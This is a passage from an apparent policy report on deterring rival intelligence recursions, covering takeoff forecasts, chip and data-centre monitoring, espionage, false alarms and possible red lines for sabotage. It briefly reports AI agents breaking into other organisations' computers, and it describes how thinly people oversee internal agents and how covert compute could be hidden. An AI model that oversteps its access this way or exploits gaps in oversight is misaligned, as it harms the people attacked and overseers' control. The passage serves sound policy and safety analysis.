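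A bigger question is how much research would speed up on the first day. Chan and colleagues start their run at today's pace, which assumes that replacing thousands of people with the equivalent of millions makes no immediate difference. If it made research ten times as fast at once, and everything else in the model stayed the same, the 18 months would shrink to about eight weeks, and a 14-week response would be too slow. Such a sudden handover is unlikely, because companies are automating research bit by bit and would already have much of the benefit before the last human researcher left. A sudden handover would also leave the AI researchers competing for the same chips. But a government needs to know the size of the first jump to tell whether it has eight weeks or 18 months, and it cannot work that out from the historical values of r.

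### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of a takeoff is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. According to a post by one of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AIs to help them but no additional computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The team then compounded these modest gains and arrived at "a one-year-or-so takeoff to superintelligence".

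This estimate is fairly close to the 18 months of the accelerating run, but the two are at most weakly independent, because both assume that gains in research ability lead to further gains faster than the problems get harder. The survey answers are useful evidence that limited computing power would restrain the first jump, but they are guesses about a situation that none of the researchers had experienced.

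The same forecasters have changed their minds several times about when the process will start. While they were writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They left the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier models had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly. By November it had published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

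The forecasters deserve credit for revising their estimates in public. But careful people using the best available data have moved the starting date by years within months, so a government planning sabotage could not safely wait for the forecasts to settle before preparing. The 2025 revision also suggests that rivals could get less warning, because if AI speeds up research only a little before it can do all the work, there is less early acceleration to notice.

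### Chips, experiments and training runs

AIs that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the other 90% went into experiments. If AI researchers have to test every promising idea on a large training run, 20 million of them sharing the same stock of chips will mostly be waiting for their turn. Building more data centres and chip factories takes years, so new chips could not end the wait within the period that matters here.

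Whether scarce computing would stop recursive self-improvement depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the models they are meant to improve. Small experiments are sometimes a poor guide to what will work in the largest models. But developers already predict the behaviour of large training runs from very small ones, and better research might make those predictions more reliable. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how companies responded to price changes to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, but their results were inconclusive.

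Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of computing and research labour and compares their progress. They also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, or twice the chips. The results would help settle whether a takeoff can happen without new data centres, but for now only the companies could obtain them.

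Even if chips are plentiful, the time each AI system takes to produce an improved successor also limits growth. Ord calls this the *generation time*. A large training run can take three months or more. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, whereas it does in the accelerating run above. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

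A minimum generation time gives only limited comfort, because a recursion can still be fast if each step is larger than the last. To use arbitrary numbers, suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and each generation adds the square of the current ability. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. If each generation takes three months, this takes one year, and nearly all of the gain comes in the last three months. A rival that needed 14 weeks to respond would have to begin while the system's ability was still 6 in order to act before it reached 1,806.

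Developers also have quicker ways to improve a system than training a new one. They can train an existing model further, or change its *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its work. If these methods could take a recursion far, generation time might be days, but nobody knows how far they could take it. Chan and colleagues list them as possible ways around the slowness of training, and say there is no direct evidence on how much that slowness would slow a recursion.

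### Whether progress was accelerating in 2026

The most widely cited measure of AI's ability to work alone is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Chan and colleagues note that if the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people several months.

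The trend is getting harder to check. In May 2026, METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that length. METR's chart therefore could not clearly show whether the pace had sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026. A horizon that doubles every 89 days takes about ten months to grow from 16 hours to a full month of human work, and one that doubles every seven months takes two years. A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research, because a model that can finish a month-long project may not do it well or choose the right one.

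Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, has no such ceiling so far. Epoch found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster after April 2024, but a data insight it published in September 2026 showed a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Over part of the same period, AI took on much more of the work at the leading companies. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 its AI system, Claude, was doing 26% of the company's research under only high-level human supervision. The leading companies' computing and staff were also growing quickly. If a recursion were already under way, one would expect these changes together to have made the best score rise faster.

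The index is still rather crude for this purpose. Its points have no natural unit, so a straight line on the chart does not mean that the abilities relevant to war or AI research have grown steadily.

Cunningham and colleagues use the index to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that speeds up even if the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. On past trends, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 raises a model's score by 6.5 points, and they assume better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least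 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. There is no direct measurement of this, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a longer period. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have produced a gain of more than ninefold.

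The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work and because speeding up engineers does not speed up research by the same amount. Correcting for either problem would put the average gain below 9% a point. However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful with each release. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is good evidence that there was no strong feedback loop throughout 2025, but weak evidence about the autumn of 2026.

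Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not yet reached the threshold and that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's analysis for this, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. The list of signatories shows that senior researchers at leading companies take a rapid takeoff seriously. These researchers have better information than outsiders, but they also have a commercial interest.

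In a METR study of August 2025, forecasters gave fairly low odds to even a moderate acceleration. The median expert saw a 20% chance that by 2029 *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) put the chance at 8%. In the previous section's example, a rival six months behind had no reason to risk a war until progress was six times as fast as today. If those forecasters were right, the threat of sabotage would probably fail to deter a race in the 2020s because nobody would have a good reason to make it.

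### Sudden jumps within a steady trend

AI abilities can improve steadily on average while one of them improves abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to take off in the near term, because computers can immediately check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. Mathematics and software might advance very quickly while work with slow or ambiguous feedback hardly changed.

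Much of cyberwarfare is on the fast side of this divide. A country could therefore gain the kind of cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues describe while broad measures of AI still showed ordinary progress. Chan and colleagues note that cyberdefence could also speed up, since it is digital too, but organisations are often slow to install the fixes. The response window for this danger could close long before anyone had built a superintelligence.

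Developers do not reliably predict such jumps in their own models. MIRI notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding weaknesses in software, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government would presumably be less able to predict these jumps than the developers themselves.

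Observers could also make the opposite mistake and take a temporary speedup for a lasting one. Cunningham and colleagues expect *growth spurts*, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the development process until little improvement is left to make. Suppose a developer uses half its computing on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if the first process no longer needed any computing, the developer would still need half as much as before. Progress would slow down again after this twofold gain. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

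A growth spurt could look much like the start of a recursion while it lasts, since both begin with AI making AI research faster. A rival that waited to see which it was would lose weeks or months of its response window, but attacking at the first sign of acceleration might start a war over a twofold efficiency gain that was about to level off by itself.

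## What a rival can see from outside

A developer whose research is speeding up can look through its own records to find out why. A foreign government must rely on satellite images, trade data, the developer's publications and whatever its spies can steal. These sources can give it a fairly good idea of how many chips a project has, but a much poorer idea of what the project is doing with them.

Jason Ross Arnold's case against MAIM, in AI Frontiers, depends largely on the claim that the inputs an observer can easily count are poor measures of progress. He also argues that progress may come in spurts too fast for spies to follow, that the work goes on in many laboratories at once, and that spying on them is itself provocative.

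### Chips, data centres and electricity

The largest sites are hard to miss. Epoch AI estimates their power, computing and cost from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build data centres. In September 2026, for instance, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the cost of a Google site in Nebraska at $9 billion, the power supply for its computers at 237 megawatts (MW) and its computing at 199,000 H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) If a research organisation can make these estimates from outside, a superpower's intelligence agencies certainly can.

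Electricity alone is a poor guide to growth in computing, however. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Its computing would grow 4.5-fold while its power grew only 1.7-fold, so a rival that tracked only the power supply would miss most of the increase.

The worldwide count is less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch has located 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The 15% understates how many chips could be located, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that the many sites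 below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, public lists of data centres also vary in completeness and accuracy, which makes satellite images useful as an independent check.

### Looking for a secret data centre

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images make undeclared data centres easy to detect. This seems right for large sites that nobody has tried to disguise. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, nearly all of which turns into heat. It fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the cooling towers it needs look odd on a building so small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling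 equipment like that of a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Joshua Clymer tested how well software can pick out data centres in satellite images. His program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is encouraging for large sites, but a success rate on ordinary buildings doesn't measure how likely a government is to find a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten don't quantify that chance, because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all their methods combined. They conclude that an observer could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

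The owner of such a site would first have to hide its power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. The reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military could perhaps run a site without drawing on the public grid. The owner could also disguise the site as something else, such as a cryptocurrency mine, which uses electricity steadily around the clock as an AI data centre does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

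*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding a data center underwater a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives. A rival would have its best chance of spotting the site during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once the site was running, its heat would probably give it away only in very shallow or calm water.

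The AI Futures Project comes closest to an overall estimate. Its Plan A is a proposed deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes its supplement on covert projects, in which the project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The team says it remains substantially uncertain, and the estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. MIRI, which wants an international halt, also expects that combining satellite images with supplier audits, inspections and whistleblowers would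 expose large covert projects. Without a treaty, rivals would lack some of these methods, and more chips could go untracked.

Still, a state with a share that small would progress slowly. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the accelerating recursion modeled by Chan and colleagues, five years' worth of progress took about 18 months. At one-sixth the speed, the same progress would take about nine years with a tenth of the chips, and far longer with a hundredth.

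A state that wanted to win a race would therefore probably use big, well-known data centres and hide what it was doing in them. This could change if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If that happens, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

### DeepSeek and the limits of counting chips

Counting chips is a sensible way to start estimating a rival's AI capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power the most robust tracker of those capabilities, and cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing that goes into a model and its score on standard tests. But a high correlation is easier to get when the models range from tiny to enormous, just as age predicts height very well among children in general but poorly among ten-year-olds. A government worried about a close competitor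 is comparing projects of similar size, where differences in method matter more.

Arnold also wants observers to track algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from less data. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a rival that counted every chip correctly but assumed last year's methods would underestimate a project's effective computing power by a factor of three.

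Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He writes that R1 cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication that Arnold quotes, took this as a sign that American intelligence had not gone beyond initial research on the company.

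The episode supports Arnold less than it first seems to, because DeepSeek was not hiding its work. In December 2024 it had published a technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1, and it released R1's weights for anyone to download. American officials could have seen much of this coming by reading what the company published, so their surprise seems to have come more from overlooking public information than from being unable to observe DeepSeek's work. The widely quoted cost of under $6 million covered only V3's final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already released, so it showed that China was closer behind than many people had thought, but it did not reveal a secret lead.

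The DeepSeek case still partly supports Arnold's argument. An observer who knew only how many chips DeepSeek had would have underestimated how close it was to the leaders. The world learned how good R1 was because DeepSeek published it, but a state that had begun a recursion would have strong reasons not to publish.

### Using a model without releasing it

Outsiders learn most about a model by using it, which they cannot do during *internal deployment*, when a developer uses a model inside the company before, or without, releasing it. This is the hardest case for a foreign observer, because a developer can use AI to build successively better AI without having any customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that AI's wider effects on society could arrive late if a developer keeps its systems within one organisation, for example to do AI research. Until then, a rival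 would have no new product to test and would see no change in the economy.

A data centre where models were doing research would not look any different from outside either. Epoch AI says that companies may use the same data centres to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers. The same chips can run a thousand copies of a model doing research or a thousand copies answering customers' questions. A rival that could measure traffic in and out of the site might notice that most of the work stayed inside, but this is also true of ordinary experiments and training runs.

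According to 404 Media, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. Epoch lists the user of the Omaha site as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but marks this as speculative.

A developer can use a model before releasing it, as OpenAI did in 2026. In October, it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. It had already announced a result from the same model in September, so for at least several weeks it had a model capable of research mathematics that the public could not test. Many of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs, so outsiders can confirm some of what the model did. But finished papers are a poor guide to how well the model would do AI research, and outsiders have them only because OpenAI decided to publish them.

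Developers used to publish more. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed results in 2022 on how computing, data and architecture affect what a model can do. The article recommends that companies resume this practice and also disclose how far they have automated their own research. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude was doing is one such disclosure. A rival would want to know this figure, but it rests on the company's own measurements, and Anthropic could stop publishing it at any time.

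A government could go further and hide a model entirely. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possibilities for what might happen when China has a model comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In one, the model stays within laboratories and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumours. The open release of many Chinese models is an advantage for American intelligence, as Arnold notes, but a company may have a better model than the one it releases.

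### Spying on the laboratories

A rival that wants to know what the computers are doing has to get inside the company. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy. At most AI companies, they say, a spy needs only one flaw in Slack (a messaging service) or the iPhone that its maker has not yet discovered. A rival would learn far more from staff messages than from cooling towers, since the messages might mention what a new model can do, how many chips the company has and what it plans next. But MIRI warns that interpreting foreign developers' opinions through espionage adds further uncertainty, and those developers often disagree about how good their models are.

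There was some evidence in 2025 that security was weak. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, criticises the "move fast and break things" ethos at AI developers and warns that components from China could carry surveillance tools into American data centres. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that officials and data centre operators told Gladstone about an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. A single theft doesn't show that a rival could keep its access for the months it would need to detect a recursion.

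American spies probably have a harder time in China than Chinese spies have in the United States. Arnold points out that the Chinese state can watch its own citizens with few restrictions and can require companies to help it. This asymmetry suits MAIM fairly well while the United States is ahead, because China has more to fear and can see more of what its rival is doing. If China took the lead, the United States would have the greater need to monitor its rival but would be less able to do so.

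Arnold also worries about how many places a rival would have to watch. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with many sites, and several more in allied countries. For now this is probably his weakest point, because few companies have enough chips for a fast recursion and a rival can concentrate its spies on those.

It is harder to say whether the laboratories were still so easy to spy on in late 2026. Leading developers tightened their controls that year, after their own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Containing an AI agent does not secure an employee's phone or stop an engineer from taking a bribe, although closer monitoring of a company's networks would presumably hinder spies too. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that security good enough to stop a superpower could take years of extreme focus, so a few months of tighter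 controls are unlikely to have achieved it. Such security would also drive out many of the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues advise companies to defend themselves against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders rather than superpowers, partly because trying to shut superpowers out would make escalation more likely.

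A recursion would make spying harder, because fewer people need to know about research that AI systems carry out, so a rival would have fewer people to recruit. Yet the rival may need human sources most. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood governments with disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. Arnold expects states to add to the noise on purpose, since a country that fears sabotage has good reason to seem less advanced than it is. Companies seeking investors have the opposite incentive.

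Spying can also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. A spy who can watch a project can often steal from it too, as Arnold notes. Hendrycks and colleagues put covert sabotage and the theft of model weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder, one above espionage. But the same intrusion could serve all three purposes, and a company that discovers an intruder in its network may not be able to tell which one he intended.

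Deterrence that relies on secret sources is also difficult because the builder has to believe that its rival is watching. If the rival proves it, the builder learns which security weakness to fix. But a builder that knows its systems are insecure can't be confident that nobody is reading its messages, and this may deter it even if the rival has learned very little.

### How many alarms would be false

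Real recursions will be rare compared with ordinary AI projects, so even good analysts will raise many false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of the projects a government watches are recursions, and that its analysts detect 80% of these but also raise the alarm over 10% of the others.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 projects are recursions, and the analysts detect 40 of them. If 95 of the 950 harmless projects also set off an alarm, the government gets 135 alarms, and about 70% of them are false. There will never be 1,000 projects of this size, but a single alarm would still have about a 70% chance of being false.

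Catching more recursions would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. Even if the analysts caught all 50, 66% of alarms would still be false. Cutting the rate of false alarms from 10% to 1% would help much more, bringing that share down to 19%. The government could also wait for confirmation from a second source that is equally reliable and makes its mistakes independently. Only 23% of its alarms would then be false, but it would miss 36% of real recursions instead of 20%. Independent sources are also hard to find. If a satellite analyst and a trade analyst both notice that a company has acquired more chips, they are relying on the same evidence and could both misread it.

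In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when in fact it is preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage could then lead to retaliation and escalation. It would also weaken deterrence, because a state that loses its data centres despite holding back learns that restraint does not protect it.

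In his example of a missed recursion, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, and China gets superintelligence first. The chance of a miss also affects whether a builder starts a recursion at all. If rivals detect only 80% of recursions, they can stop at most 80%, even if every attack works. That is too few to deter a state that values success at nine times the loss from failure.

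A government might attack even when it thinks the alarm is probably false, because missing a recursion could be so harmful. With the numbers above, it would have reason to attack if it considered a miss more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless project.

### Is poor visibility a problem with MAIM?

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because governments that fear one another's AI projects will spy on them, misread them and perhaps attack them.

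This is a fair reply to critics who blame MAIM for the danger of mistaken attacks, but it doesn't address the objection that the threat will fail to deter. A state will hold back only if it expects its rivals to notice its progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM would improve visibility, because the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies alone. MIRI calls this circular, because the state would be threatening to respond to something it cannot see in order to get the access that would let it see. MIRI thinks the state would have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI instead, and that other states would have reason to resist this as blackmail.

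The reasoning is not completely circular, though, because a government can already see the large data centres. It could threaten to sabotage them unless their owners show what they are doing. In the example above, 95 of the 135 alarms concern harmless projects, whose owners would have good reason to accept an inspection that didn't reveal their secrets. An owner hiding a recursion would refuse, but some owners of harmless projects might also refuse, for fear that the inspectors had come to steal those secrets.

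## Which development would trigger sabotage

A government that demands inspections has to tell the inspectors what to look for, so it must first decide which development would trigger sabotage. MIRI's checklist for deterrence includes three conditions for such a red line: a rival cannot reach the feared outcome without crossing it, the state making the threat can monitor it, and that state can communicate it clearly.

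MIRI uses the example of Taiwan, where the United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion and its implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack. That red line meets three conditions: China cannot invade without crossing it, the whole world would notice, and both governments know what an invasion is. Washington leaves open only how it would respond. No event in AI development is as clear as an invasion, and every red line that people have suggested fails at least one of the three conditions.

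### AGI and dangerous capabilities

AGI is the most familiar candidate and probably the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because people use the term in many different ways and AI's abilities develop too unevenly for AGI to arrive at a clear point. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A system that can't fold clothes might not cross a red line at AGI but could still endanger national security. Without an agreed definition, states also can't tell when a rival has crossed that line. Hendrycks and Khoja call such thresholds "vacuous" and agree that threats based on them would do little to shape a rival's expectations.

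Hendrycks and colleagues would rather base policy on three specific capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Virology matters mainly because of terrorists. Cyberattack is a more plausible red line between great powers, and a developer could hardly reach superintelligence without crossing it. MIRI points out that the abilities of leading models advance together, so making a model better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Presumably it will be better at hacking too. A red line at cyberattack would therefore be far too broad, because a company could cross it just by making a better programming assistant.

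Even the developer would also find it hard to recognise when a model had crossed a red line. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. A rival whose red line was cyberattack capability would have had to consider sabotage after the model already existed, and over a finding that OpenAI itself was unsure of.

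Another problem with prohibiting a particular model is that researchers can shift their computing to other models. In the week after the new restrictions, OpenAI's researchers used 59% less computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models, but increased use for other models made up for about 85% of the reduction. If a foreign government forced a company to give up one dangerous model, the company might be using the same chips for another a week later.

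### Training runs and concentrations of chips

A limit on the size of training runs is the clearest red line because it is a number, but a developer can make progress without crossing it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that better software alone could bring very rapid progress, while most proposals for governing AI rely on controlling hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer can train an equally capable model two years later with a run one-ninth the size. The limit would have to keep falling, and it would apply to more companies each year. Recursive self-improvement might not need a huge run if it consisted of thousands of small experiments and improvements to existing models. The limit is also hard to monitor, because an observer who can count the chips in a building still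 can't tell one large run from many small ones.

Chips are easier to observe. MIRI recommends moving the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. For now, this line is also fairly hard to evade, because a fast recursion needs a great many chips. But the AI industry crossed it long ago, with sites such as Google's in Omaha. A limit low enough to rule out a recursion would also prohibit many data centres that serve ordinary customers.

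MIRI accepts this drawback because it wants to prevent advanced AI altogether, and acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. But a government would struggle to make a credible threat to attack data centres over work that has gone on there for years, unless the other side had first agreed to a limit.

### Fully autonomous research

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to draw the line at an intelligence recursion. MIRI quotes a post in which Hendrycks gives the example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". This is a specific activity and leads more directly to superintelligence than a large data centre does, so a government would find sabotage easier to justify. They don't want to forbid recursion forever and can imagine a slow one that many countries supervise together, so a rival has to recognise a recursion that one state runs alone.

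The word "fully" weakens this red line because a developer can automate research in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, call this problem *salami slicing*, which means making gains so small that no single one seems worth a fight. A developer might first let AI write code, then run experiments, then analyse the results, and finally choose the next experiment. Because each step is small, a rival that tolerated one would find it hard to explain why the next justified an attack. This could happen even if the developer isn't trying to evade a threat, since companies usually automate work bit by bit.

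Research could also become dangerously fast before the last step. In a review of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI research might accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work that people do today and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then takes 1 − f of the time it used to, so

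highest possible pace = 1/(1 − f).

If AI does 90% of the work and people do the rest, research can be up to ten times as fast, and at 95% up to twenty times as fast. The actual speedup would be smaller, because AI's share also takes time and experiments have to wait for chips. Even so, a developer might reach superintelligence, or come very close, without fully autonomous research and therefore without a recursion.

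A developer could also technically comply with the rule by having someone approve whatever the AI systems propose. Hendrycks and colleagues think meaningful human inspection would greatly slow a recursion, so a red line that is crossed when meaningful inspection ends would be harder to get around. That line would also be much harder to monitor, since a foreign government would have to judge how carefully a company's employees read what they approve.

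### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

Public tests can't show how far a company has automated its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development takes evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published some of this evidence in September 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL0, the bottom of the scale, AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, the top of the scale, it would find a problem, decide what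 to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

To make the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how much of each task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge work done by AI is risky. If both Claude models tend to overrate what Claude can do, the second will not correct the first. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably too large to result from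 this kind of error alone, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This describes what the system can do, while Anthropic's index describes how much of the work AI is doing, so comparing the two doesn't show which company is closer to a recursion.

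It also reports that by mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. But running time is not the same as useful work, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

People also still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that its agents produced. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not started a recursion, but the amount of text is a poor way to watch for one. Running an experiment takes thousands of lines of code, while deciding that it is worth running takes one sentence, so that fraction might hardly change if AI took over the decisions.

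### Had anyone crossed the line?

A foreign government relying on the published evidence would have had to conclude that neither company had crossed the recursion line by September 2026. Anthropic reported no fully autonomous work, and OpenAI's system worked under human direction. Even completely handing over the 26% of work that Claude led would by itself make research at most 1.35 times as fast, although AI was also speeding up much of the other work.

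But part of Hendrycks's description already applied. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, which is a fleet of thousands. Only "fully automated" was missing, and that depends on the difference between AL4 and AL5. The same model on the same chips could do the same task at either level. The levels differ in whether somebody supervises it, and a company can change that without buying or building anything a satellite could see.

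A government also would not learn much by looking for the point at which people stop paying attention. Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions by its agents in August, while one of its monitoring systems passed about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. People saw more than those 50 cases, because researchers also supervise their own agents. But they could have examined only a small part of what the agents did, even though the company had not crossed the line.

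Insiders also find the question difficult. When Anthropic assessed in early 2026 whether its Opus 4.6 model could do the work of entry-level researchers, the model had already reached the top scores on most tests of working independently, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company, found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

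Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This was a reasonable precaution, but some of the facts a rival would need to check whether a red line had been crossed would also help it catch up. Spies might obtain those facts, but they would then face the same problem as METR, probably with fewer documents and nobody to ask.

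### Whether a vague line can deter

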